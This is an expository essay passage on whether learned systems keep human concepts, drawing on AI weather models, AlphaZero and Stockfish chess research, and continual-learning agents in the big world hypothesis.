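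Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS forecasts several days ahead typically have errors 5 to 15 per cent smaller than the physical model's. AIFS rain forecasts are as good as physical forecasts made half a day to a day closer to the event. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but it tends to underestimate their strength. Each AIFS forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy that a physical forecast does.

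AIFS still needs the physical model, because its starting state comes from a physics-based analysis of the latest observations. People also decide which variables the network receives and predicts, and ECMWF planned to add more for 2026. AIFS's temperature forecasts therefore don't show that a network would use temperature as a variable if people hadn't specified it.

The numbers passed between a network's layers give better evidence, because nobody assigns them meanings. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) studied these numbers in GraphCast, Google DeepMind's forecasting network. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the numbers as a combination of a few features from a large set. One feature corresponded to tropical cyclones, and changing it changed the forecast cyclone in a physically consistent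 way.

*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) found features in GraphCast that match convection and rotating air near the ground. Strengthening the convection feature reduced GraphCast's pressure errors in seven cyclones by 2 to 75 per cent. The researchers chose the best adjustment for each storm after comparing the results with what had happened, so the experiment shows that the feature influences forecasts, but not that adjusting it could have improved them in advance. Other features mattered for accuracy but had no conventional physical meaning. They were tied to the mesh of points on which GraphCast does its calculations, so a network with a different mesh might not use them.

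The method tends to favour familiar concepts, since researchers look for features that match phenomena they already know. Autoencoders trained on the same data also learn different features, according to earlier work cited in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026), which relates single features to cyclones' position, strength and pressure pattern. GraphCast probably represents cyclones, but the boundaries of any one feature may come from the autoencoder.

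### Lorenz's limit

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurements can extend weather forecasts only up to a limit. An error in measuring a small eddy quickly spoils the forecast of that eddy, then of larger ones around it, and eventually of whole weather systems. Because small eddies change faster than large ones, each further improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the one before.

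Suppose that halving the size of the smallest eddies we can measure adds one day to the forecast, and that each further halving adds 63 per cent as much as the one before, the ratio in a standard theory of turbulence. Ten halvings then add 2.68 days, and infinitely many would add only 2.70. In simpler chaotic systems, such as the Lorenz equations that Finzi and colleagues used, errors grow at a steady rate, so every extra digit of precision adds the same amount of time to the forecast. The usual estimate of how far ahead the weather can be forecast is about two weeks, which goes back to the meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues.

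If Lorenz is right, no improvement in computing or measurement will let anyone forecast the exact weather on a day several months ahead. The best available summary is then the climate for that time of year, adjusted for slow influences such as ocean temperatures. Forecasters may refine those statistics but will never be able to replace them with a detailed forecast.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the two-week limit with learned models. They adjusted the starting state of past forecasts to minimize the network's errors, and got skilful forecasts to at least 33 days. But the adjustments required data on the later weather, which a real forecaster doesn't have. They also defined predictability differently from Lorenz, as the time beyond which changing the starting state no longer reduces the error. *The Recipe Matters More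 Than the Kitchen* (2026), a theoretical paper, interprets the result as applying only to certain slowly changing patterns, and holds that the two-week limit still applies to the full state of the atmosphere.

Learned models may not be suitable for the test. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) gave learned models slightly different starting states and compared how fast the forecasts drifted apart. In physical models, tiny differences grow explosively at first, as Lorenz expected, but in the learned models they grew at a slow, steady rate. The networks could also be trained to run backwards, although running the physical equations backwards makes errors explode. One network predicted the weather up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

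Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace all this to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested the idea on a toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given the full data showed the explosive growth of errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks given only the slow variables at long intervals. The four versions of Pangu-Weather, Huawei's forecasting network, show a similar pattern. The version that steps 24 hours at a time stays skilful for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version for 2.0 days.

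The number of steps may be a simpler explanation for part of the Pangu-Weather gap. A nine-day forecast takes 9 steps with the first version and 216 with the second, and the network can add new errors at every step. In the toy atmosphere, though, performance also worsened as the data included more variables, which the number of steps doesn't explain.

Real networks can do worse when given more detail, although an ideal predictor never would, because it could ignore whatever it didn't need. When trained on coarse data, networks learn the average effect of small motions on large ones and avoid the errors that quickly arise from following each motion. This implicit parameterisation may help explain why 40 years of data were enough, when one earlier estimate was that 10³⁰ years would be needed. But learned models predict extremes poorly when these are unlike anything in their training data, and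 Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that the missing detail is part of the reason.

### Why temperature and pressure stayed

Through all these changes, forecasters kept temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. A finer grid refines these variables by replacing, for example, one average temperature with several, from which forecasters can recover the old average. The variables also have a physical advantage over "convective rain", because air, like the argon in the box, has a well-defined temperature and pressure even in a cubic millimetre, and the equations of motion use both at every grid spacing.

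Forecasters still use the concept of a front, the boundary between warm and cold air, although ECMWF's equations have no variable for it. A front appears in the output as a sharp change between neighbouring grid cells. The move to a 16 km grid in 2010 made fronts clearer without redefining them. But a computer can forecast the rain along a front without identifying the front, so the fronts on weather maps show only that the concept helps people.

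The familiar variables also persist because of custom. *DAWP* (2025) notes that most learned models still depend on reanalysis, and therefore on the variables of physical models. Users build their own software around the forecasts, and ECMWF warned them that the May 2026 upgrade could seriously affect it. ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026) reports that the centre had to recalibrate its own rainfall products for the new convection scheme. Forecasts give the temperature two metres above the ground because people and their weather stations are near that height, not because of the dynamics of the air.

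Evidence from a network called GraphDOP helps a little to separate the two explanations. GraphDOP learns directly from satellite and ground observations, with no reanalysis, and represents the atmosphere at 40,320 points, each with 1,024 unnamed numbers (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025, *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*). In November 2022 the remains of Hurricane Martin reached Ireland as an intense storm. Laloyaux and colleagues examined which satellite readings of water vapour most affected GraphDOP's forecast of the pressure there. For the one-day forecast, these readings came from just to the west, where the storm was. For the two- and three-day forecasts, they came from further west, around the low-pressure systems of the time. Laloyaux and colleagues call part of their interpretation speculative, but the network seems to have learned to follow these systems without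 being given a physical model's description of them.

GraphDOP still had to predict thermometer and barometer readings, so it had to account for temperature and pressure. Efficiency better explains why these two quantities remain in use, while custom better explains the exact list of heights and products. A network trained only on satellite radiation, with no thermometer readings, would be a stricter test. Many satellite channels respond to the temperature of the same layer of air, so the natural latent theorem gives some reason to expect that researchers could read temperature from such a network's internal numbers.

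## Chess: known rules, human concepts and stronger players

Chess players see the whole board, the rules fit on a page, and the aim never changes. Nobody can play perfectly because there are more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions, far too many to search. Players therefore judge positions by summaries such as *material* (who has more or better pieces), *king safety*, *mobility* (how freely the pieces can move) and *pawn structure*. Since the rules and aim are fixed, only greater skill or different experience can explain why a player drops one of these summaries. Computers have long been much stronger than any person, so we can use chess to study what stronger players do with the old summaries.

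### Reading human concepts out of AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an evaluation between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win). A search then uses the network to explore possible continuations.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network alone. They needed definitions that a computer could apply, and took many of them from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose authors had written formulas for material, king safety, threats and so on. They added 116 definitions of their own. For each concept *c*, they did the following:

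1. They computed *c* for up to 100,000 positions from human games.
2. They fed the same positions to AlphaZero's network and recorded *z*, the 16,384 numbers that one of its 20 layers passes on.
3. They trained a *probe*, a formula of the form w·z + b, to reproduce *c* from those numbers. (For yes-or-no concepts, the formula gives a probability.) A penalty pushed most of the weights *w* to zero.
4. They tested the probe on 30,000 other positions.

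They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of a million-step training run. A score of 1 means the probe reproduces the concept perfectly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than guessing.

Each of these concepts is a function of the position, so someone with enough time could compute it from the network's input. A probe can do little more than multiply numbers by weights and add them up, so its score measures how much of the computation the network has already done. For many concepts, probes scored poorly on the raw input and on an untrained network, so the high scores on the trained network reflect what training added.

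The score for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position passed 0.75 by the tenth layer after 64,000 training steps. In a longer preprint, McGrath and colleagues (2021) also checked which concepts helped to predict AlphaZero's own evaluations. Material began to help at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. *Space*, a measure of how much of the board a player controls, came later and contributed little. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) recounts that the bishop pair, the advantage of having both bishops, became clearest very late in training.

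The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik provided a partial check on this timetable by reviewing games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he had seen any of the measurements. He thought the 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version because it evaluated material better, and that the 64,000-step version's main advantage over the 32,000-step version was its understanding of king safety.

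A second training run, with the same kind of network and the same training method, developed the concepts in much the same order. But runs differed where chess allows more than one good move. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs gave about 90 per cent of the probability for Black's third move to the Berlin Defence, and the other two gave nearly as much to the older move, a pawn to a6. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two moves.

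### Concepts that became harder to read

As AlphaZero got stronger, the probes for a few concepts became less accurate. They predicted Stockfish's score for threats more accurately for a while, then less accurately. After 100,000 training steps, they also became less accurate at predicting Stockfish's score for material from the later layers.

Probe accuracy for a concept can drop in a later layer even if the network as a whole hasn't lost the concept. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers may use a concept computed earlier and then discard it, or may store it in a form that a simple probe can't read. They also point out that Stockfish's formulas reflect its programmers' opinions. Its threats score combines many threats using weights that a programmer chose, and its material score includes adjustments for the position.

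Probes could still accurately detect simpler facts, including whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. The difference in the number of pieces became easier to read in deeper layers. AlphaZero seems to have kept these facts but weighed them differently from the programmers. Anyone with the facts can still work out the old score, so this is not a re-carving.

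The probe's largest errors show one reason AlphaZero and Stockfish weigh positions differently. In the 12 positions where the probe most overrated White relative to Stockfish's evaluation, Black's queen could be taken. Stockfish's search follows a sequence of captures to its end before evaluating the result, so its formula doesn't need to allow for a capture in progress. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the remaining captures. The summary of a position that each program needs therefore depends on what the rest of the program computes, even though both play the same game with the same aim.

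### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that someone can compute a concept from the network's internal numbers, but not that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the fact that probes detect correlations rather than causes as one of the two main problems with probing. A probe might also detect something that tends to accompany the concept instead of the concept itself. Changing one concept while holding the others fixed would help settle these questions, but this is often impossible in chess. If a queen is shielding its king from check, for example, moving the queen away to remove a threat to it also exposes the king.

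Researchers can intervene inside the network instead. In *activation patching*, they run the network on a slightly altered position, copy some of the numbers it computes into a run on the original position, and check whether its move changes. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) applies this method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. Its network appears to consider future moves even without a search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override this look-ahead, so a result the network has computed may not determine its move.

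Another limit is that McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts they had defined in advance, which they tested on positions from human games. Several concepts about pawns scored poorly, perhaps because there are many pawns and the probes could use only a few numbers. A network could also rely on summaries nobody has thought to define. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) avoids part of this problem by extracting features from a network first and interpreting them afterwards. The researchers study the squares that activate each feature most strongly, then check their interpretation with rule-based tests. Three chess players also rated how consistent the features were. But people still have to interpret the features, which favours familiar concepts, as with GraphCast.

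*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster strength without search. Its strength drops close to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces but keeps their usual moves. Much of what the network learned must therefore depend on the kinds of position that ordinary games produce, and not on the rules alone.

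### What the pieces are worth

Beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, estimated piece values from 10,000 fast games that AlphaZero played against itself. They predicted each result as tanh(w·d), where *d* lists the differences between the two players' counts of each piece and *w* lists the weights. They then divided the weights by the pawn's, so that a pawn is worth 1. They did the same for versions of AlphaZero trained under altered rules.

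| Source of the values | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaZero, ordinary chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero, no castling | 1 | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| AlphaZero, pawns may always advance two squares | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| AlphaZero, pawns may also move sideways | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

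The values for ordinary chess are close to the traditional ones, and the higher value for the bishop agrees with what strong players already thought. Training without human games therefore only revised the estimates of what each piece is worth. The large changes in the last two rows come mostly from the pawn, which becomes more useful when it can move more freely. A queen is worth 3.1 to 3.3 knights in every row for AlphaZero.

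The formula contains only piece counts, so fitting it would have given each piece a value however AlphaZero chose its moves. The close match shows that the traditional values summarise very strong play well, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero adds up points. McGrath and colleagues fitted a similar formula to the network's own evaluations, and the resulting piece values also approached the traditional ones after 128,000 training steps.

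### Looking for concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for ideas missing from human play. They first compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. In two of the network's later layers, AlphaZero's positions varied in more independent directions than the grandmasters' did, so Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts there.

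They represented each concept as a direction *v* in a layer's space of numbers. To find one, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with worse lines that the search had considered. They then looked for the *v* with the smallest total weight that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a worse one. (If the plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) They kept a concept only if another AI system played such positions better after studying examples, and only if the concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

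In one example, White has a natural attack on the black king that begins with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the idea roughly as manoeuvring across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to some examples and tried again. Their scores are in the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues.

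| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the smallest gain was a single puzzle. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters may partly have become better at guessing its style. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary.

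The grandmasters' comments indicated that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. Schut and colleagues found that the new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that go against traditional principles. They suspect that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in which concepts they consider relevant in a given position. If so, a player who learns from AlphaZero adds to the old concepts and applies them differently, but doesn't have to redefine them.

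However, the method favours that outcome, because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in a layer and that another system can learn from examples. If AlphaZero had concepts that were hard to teach, the grandmasters would never have seen them. The novelty test also compares only games, so it could count an idea as new even if grandmasters understand it but rarely get to play it.

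### Stockfish gives up its hand-written evaluation

Stockfish later stopped using the kind of hand-written formulas that McGrath and colleagues had treated as a catalogue of human concepts. From version 12 on, a small, fast neural network evaluated most positions. The developers kept the hand-written evaluation without improving it, then removed it in July 2023. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* explains that it made up about a quarter of the program's code but was by then used only when one side was far ahead in material. There, its speed mattered more than its accuracy.

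The developers tested the removal in three sets of 100,000 games. Stockfish lost 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 points of Elo, the standard measure of playing strength. A difference of 2 points means the stronger side scores about 50.3 per cent. These tests show how little the formulas still added once a network was doing most of the evaluation. Measuring how much better the network was than the formulas would require a match between the two.

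This is a retirement under the definitions used here. Anyone can still run the old code on any position and get its score for king safety, but the program no longer needs it. Material stayed in use a little longer. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the hand-written evaluation, counted material to choose between its main network and a second, smaller one for easily decided positions.

Other human concepts came back in a different form. Stockfish's developers had given up the weights that programmers once assigned to threats, but in 2026 they gave Stockfish 18's network direct information about which pieces are under threat. They report a gain of up to 46 Elo points over version 17, though this includes every other improvement in the release. For Stockfish 19, they removed some threat inputs as redundant, added inputs that describe pairs of pawns, and retired the smaller network. A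 network can work out threats and pawn pairs from the positions of the pieces, but it has only a tiny fraction of a second for each evaluation, so supplying them directly can help.

Stockfish's networks are not independent evidence of convergence with AlphaZero, because the developers train them on positions that a strong Leela network has scored.

### Endgames that computers have solved

When few pieces remain, computers can replace judgement altogether with endgame tablebases, the stored results of perfect play by both sides. A program builds the table for a given set of pieces by working backwards:

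1. It lists every position and marks the checkmates as lost for the player to move.
2. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Whatever is left is a draw.

Tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. There are about 4 × 10¹⁴ such positions, a tiny share of all chess positions. Using the tables, a program can play them perfectly without any concept of king safety or material, much as the Rule 54 networks apparently stopped needing moving patterns once they could run the rule. A short program can generate the tables from the rules, but generating them takes so much time and memory that players consult stored copies.

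The tables showed that some old assessments were wrong. In 1851 the analysts Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive set-up for a king and knight against a king and two bishops, and players long thought this ending was drawn. In the 1980s the computer scientist Ken Thompson computed every position and found that the bishops generally win, although it can take up to 66 moves. Players kept the category "two bishops against a knight" and re-estimated only its result.

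The same ending shows a weakness of the traditional piece values. Two bishops against a knight is 6 points against 3, and so is a bishop and knight against a knight, but the second ending is usually a draw. A player who records only the point totals can't tell the two endings apart. Recording which pieces each side has separates them and still lets the player work out the totals, so the change is a refinement.

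The longest known wins are far longer than any in human play. One seven-piece position, with a queen and pawn against a rook, bishop and knight, takes 549 moves to reach checkmate. An incomplete search of eight-piece endings has found a win that takes at least 584 moves.

People have found summaries for some endings that take a long time to win. In 1777 François-André Danican Philidor published a method for part of the checkmate with bishop and knight, and the tables show that this ending needs at most 33 moves from almost any starting position. For two bishops against a knight, specialists who studied the tables could describe the main stages using concepts that players already had. The bishops force the knight out of its defensive set-up in one corner, then stop it from rebuilding the set-up in another.

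Players have no comparable description of the longest wins. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a 262-move win with rook and knight against two knights, and judged that a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than a beginner. Such wins may have no summary short enough for a person to use. But few people have looked for one, since these endings rarely occur, and failing to find a summary doesn't prove that none exists.

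Even a complete table doesn't answer every question a player has. Most positions with a rook and bishop against a rook are draws with perfect play, but the defence is difficult. The English grandmaster Keith Arkell has reportedly reached this ending 27 times with the extra bishop and won every time. A player choosing between two drawn positions against a human opponent needs to know which is harder to defend, and that depends on the opponent as well as the rules.

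## Agents that keep learning because the world is larger than they are

Most agents see only the part of the world they are in, and what they learn there may be wrong elsewhere. Suppose an agent alternates forever between two rooms, spending 100 steps in each before switching. At every step it predicts a value that is always 0 in one room and always 1 in the other. It can store only one number and can't sense which room it is in. If it must always make the same prediction, the best choice is 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. If it predicts the last value it saw, it is wrong only on the first step after each switch, and its mean squared error is 0.01.

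The rules of this world never change, but the agent still gains by continuing to adjust because one number can't describe both rooms. Researchers call this *tracking*, as opposed to *converging* on a fixed answer. Tracking is the basis of the most direct argument that revision never ends, which is that an agent smaller than its world will always have something new to adjust to.

How fast the agent should adjust depends on its data. Suppose it moves its stored number *w* a fraction α of the way towards each value *x* that it sees:

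w ← w + α(x − w)

Copying the last value means setting α to 1. If every reading contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1, copying gives a mean squared error of 1.01, four times that of the fixed guess. With α = 0.1, the mean squared error is about 0.105.

In all these changes, the agent re-estimates the same variable, "the value in the room I am in", which it never replaces. If it also knew the schedule and had eight more bits to count its steps, it could predict every value correctly and would have nothing left to learn.

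### Tracking in worlds with fixed rules

Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) showed in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that tracking can beat any converging method even in a stationary environment, one whose rules stay the same. Koop's master's thesis, *Investigating Experience* (2008), describes experiments of this kind in detail.

One of them uses a world of 20 positions, ten adjacent black ones and ten adjacent white ones. At each step, the agent either moves one place at random or looks at the colour of its position. It stores one number *w*, from which it calculates the probability that it will see black:

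y = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

After each look, the agent adds α(s − y) to *w*, where *s* is 1 for black and 0 for white. Its penalty is ln(1/p), where *p* is the probability it had given the colour it saw. An agent that converges ends up giving black a probability of one half, so its average penalty is 0.69.

| Share of steps spent looking | Best α | Average penalty when tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.10 |
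| 50% | 4 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.45 |

Tracking helps most when the agent looks often, because it has seldom crossed the border between colours since its last look. With a very large α, tracking did worse than never adjusting. The agent's predictions of one colour became so confident that it took many looks to reverse them after it crossed the border. When the agent looked rarely, Koop improved its predictions by also shrinking *w* towards zero at every step, so that old observations gradually lost influence.

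Koop also reports experiments with the board game Go on a five-by-five board. Players take turns placing stones and try to surround territory. A group of stones is safe from capture if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*. Her programs scored a position by adding up the weights of the small patterns of stones in it, then converted the total into a probability of winning. The converging program learned its weights in advance from 250,000 games against itself. The tracking program started every game with small random weights, and before each move it simulated 10,000 games against itself from the current position.

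| Largest pattern | Pattern variables | Games won by the tracking program | Training time per game, tracking / converging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 75 | 62.5% | 3.5 / 10.1 minutes |
| 2 × 2 | 1,371 | 80.5% | 5.7 / 13.8 minutes |
| 3 × 3 | 178,518 | 86.5% | 9.1 / 22.2 minutes |

On such a small board, a stone in the centre is usually valuable, so the converging program gives it a high weight. But in one of Koop's positions, Black loses by playing there and wins by playing near the corner, which gives Black's group a second eye. The tracking program learned the centre's value in that position.

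Some of the tracking program's advantage may come from computation during the game rather than from tracking itself. The imaginary games it played partly served as a search through the consequences of the current position, while the converging program relied only on its stored weights. However, the tracking program used less than half as much training time.

Tracking changed the weights but not the patterns, so the program kept using "black stone in the centre" as a variable. General knowledge also remained useful. A later program by Silver combined permanent weights, learned in advance, with temporary ones for the current game. Against the weakest setting of GnuGo, an open-source program, it won 5 per cent of games with permanent weights alone, 18 per cent with temporary weights alone and 32 per cent with both.

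Koop also let an agent in the 20-position world learn its own α, and the agent found the best value. So an agent can settle on how fast to change its estimates even if the estimates never stop changing.

### The big world hypothesis

In 2024 the computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the *big world hypothesis*, that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. In an earlier talk, summarised by the Canadian AI institute Amii (2023), Javed said that such an agent lacks the capacity to represent the best way to act, even with infinite data. He concluded that methods that need little computation and never stop learning are promising for such agents.

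One objection is that agents' computing power is growing. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Javed and Sutton's main reply is that the world becomes more complex as computing power grows. This is plausible if the world contains other agents that use the same computing power, as in Crutchfield's argument for open-ended innovation. It is less plausible for a gas or the atmosphere, whose complexity doesn't increase with computing power.

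*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, under which learned simulators might converge on the process that generates reality, and agents could train in them once, with no need to learn more afterwards. The two hypotheses conflict over whether an agent can ever stop learning, but not necessarily over its concepts. For example, two agents could agree that temperature is worth tracking and still need to update their readings forever.

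Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) point out in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a stationary environment can appear nonstationary to an agent with limited capacity. Such an agent's *regret*, the gap between its performance and the best possible, typically persists, whereas in most traditional theories of learning it vanishes. They add that an agent doesn't need to remember information that never becomes relevant again.

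### An agent made from the cells of its world

Researchers who study small agents in big worlds have often set the agents' limits themselves, for example by capping their memory. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such caps can be arbitrary and can hide the benefits of making agents larger. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, they instead derive an agent's limits from the fact that it is part of its environment.

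Their environment is *universal*, meaning that it can run any computation, and *local*, meaning that every cell follows the same rule and depends on a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life is an example. The agent is an automaton that occupies finitely many cells, some for input, some for output and some for its memory θ. At each of its steps, it does three things:

1. It reads an input *x*.
2. It produces an output y = π(x; θ).
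3. It replaces its memory with u(x; θ).

The environment's ordinary rule carries out all of these steps. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, from the agent's perspective, the rest of the world behaves like a process whose state the agent can influence but not fully see.

The agent's capacity is limited because it has finitely many memory cells. With ten binary cells it has 1,024 memory states, so on a constant input it must start repeating within 1,024 steps. More cells raise this limit, but the environment has no limit on its size. The agent also can't observe arbitrarily small parts of the world, because its own inputs take up space. The environment may need several ticks to carry out one of the agent's steps, so the agent generally can't follow the world at full speed.

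### What interactivity measures

None of this shows that the agent must keep learning. A fixed programme might be the best use of a small memory. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore propose a goal that they call *interactivity*. Let K(a | b) be the length of the shortest program that prints *a* when given *b*. The agent's behaviour is the sequence of its inputs and outputs, and its interactivity over the next *T* steps is

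I_T = K(next T steps) − K(next T steps | past behaviour).

Interactivity is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. An agent that always outputs 0 scores about zero because its behaviour is simple. An agent that outputs 1,000 coin flips also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help to predict them. An agent that repeats a fixed, random block of 1,000 bits scores about 1,000 once it has output the whole block, because the block is complex but the agent's past already contains it.

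Lewandowski and colleagues' first theorem is that an agent with capacity *C* has a maximum interactivity between a fraction of *C* and *C* itself, give or take a constant. For the upper bound, they argue that an agent's behaviour can't be more complex than the agent, because the agent generates it. This argument is sound for an agent that observes only its own outputs, but the formula also counts inputs, which come from the world. A tiny agent that receives a repeating signal a million bits long would have an interactivity of about a million bits, far above its capacity.

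Their other theorem is that an agent seeking to maximise interactivity is limited by its capacity and is suboptimal if it stops learning. How much this implies about revising concepts depends on what counts as learning. For an automaton, they define it as any change in the memory θ. An automaton whose memory never changes again can only react to its present input, and can't even count. The agent that repeats its 1,000-bit block meets their definition, because it has about ten more bits that change as it keeps its place in the block. It comes close to the maximum interactivity for its size, yet it does the same thing forever and never changes a concept.

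Algorithmic complexity is generally uncomputable, so for practical learning agents Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction errors. They let one predictor keep learning and freeze a copy of it at its present parameters. The agent's approximate interactivity is

Î_T ≈ Σ [(error of the frozen predictor)² − (error of the learning predictor)²],

where the sum runs over the coming steps. If the predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and the score is zero. If only the agent's policy for choosing actions stops changing, the predictor can eventually master the resulting behaviour, and further learning again gains nothing. With this measure, the theorem is close to a restatement of the objective, since an agent rewarded for the benefits of learning needs to learn.

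The copying agent in the two rooms would score well on a simple version of this measure. Over the next 200 steps, a frozen copy of its prediction would accumulate a squared error of 100, while the agent would accumulate 2. Learning would reduce its error by 98, although the agent only re-estimates one variable.

In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) had already suggested a less specialised goal, which is for an agent to minimise its average error over an infinite future, within a limit on its capacity. This goal doesn't reward learning for its own sake, so if an agent with this goal still has to keep learning, the reason is its environment. The two-room agent has to keep learning for this reason, but agents in other environments may not.

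### Linear networks kept going and ReLU networks did not

Lewandowski and colleagues tested interactivity in an experiment without an outside world. Each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, and the agent observed only its previous action. A linear predictor tried to learn the sequence of actions as it unfolded. The researchers trained a policy network to choose actions that the learning predictor could anticipate but a frozen copy could not.

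They compared two kinds of policy network. A deep ReLU network, a standard design, replaces negative numbers with zero between layers. A deep linear network omits that step, so at any moment its layers together amount to a single linear formula. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing waves that kept changing. A fixed linear predictor could follow these waves briefly, but only one that kept learning could follow them for long. Making the linear network wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped a lot.

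Lewandowski and colleagues connect the failure to *loss of plasticity*, in which networks that train for a long time on changing data gradually lose the ability to learn. This counts against the forecast that real agents will revise their concepts without end, because a learner may have every incentive to keep changing and still become unable to do it usefully.

Even the successful agents give little evidence of re-carving. Their predictor used the same 1,000 variables throughout and changed only the coefficients relating them, which is closer to re-estimation. The policy network's inner layers may have changed more deeply, but the experiment measured the network's behaviour, not its concepts.

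### From endless adjustment to endless re-carving

Most agents don't seek interactivity. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees can do its job for decades without learning anything, however large the world is. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour with the same interactivity or less, including the behaviour that earns the most reward. If they are right, interactivity is a useful sign of general ability. But an agent with some other goal wouldn't necessarily have to keep learning after achieving it.

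Tracking can sometimes mean re-carving, as a variation on the two rooms shows. Suppose the agent collects fruit that is red or blue and round or long, with all four kinds equally common. In one room the red fruit is edible, and in the other the round fruit is. The agent can record only one bit about each fruit before deciding later whether to eat it, and it still can't sense which room it is in. Any fixed rule is right at most 75 per cent of the time. An agent that switches between recording colour and recording shape can do better. If it meets 100 fruits per visit, needs ten to notice each change of room, and gets half of those ten right, it is right 95 per cent of the time. Neither label can be computed from the other, so this agent re-carves at every change of room, forever, even though the world's rules are fixed.

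The agent never needs a third concept, though. If it could record two bits, it would keep both colour and shape, and would never have to change its concepts, though it would have to keep re-estimating which one mattered.

The agent would need new concepts forever only if it kept entering rooms where previously irrelevant features determined what was edible, lacked the memory to keep the old features, and had no broader summary that worked in every room. Such worlds are possible, and Kumar, Marklund and colleagues' point about harmless forgetting would apply to any rooms the agent never revisits. But an agent that studies gases or the weather finds that temperature matters in nearly every "room" it enters. The size of the world doesn't determine which of these situations an agent is in.

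### Whether shifts become rarer

Re-carving might also continue forever but become so rare that it hardly ever disturbs an agent's goals or causes an ontological crisis. One argument that it does become rarer is that discoveries that overturn a whole field's concepts seem less frequent than a century ago, even though there are more scientists than ever and they publish more papers. Producing something that existing concepts can't handle now tends to require equipment such as a giant particle accelerator. One would expect this if the concepts already fit most of the world well and few large errors remained.

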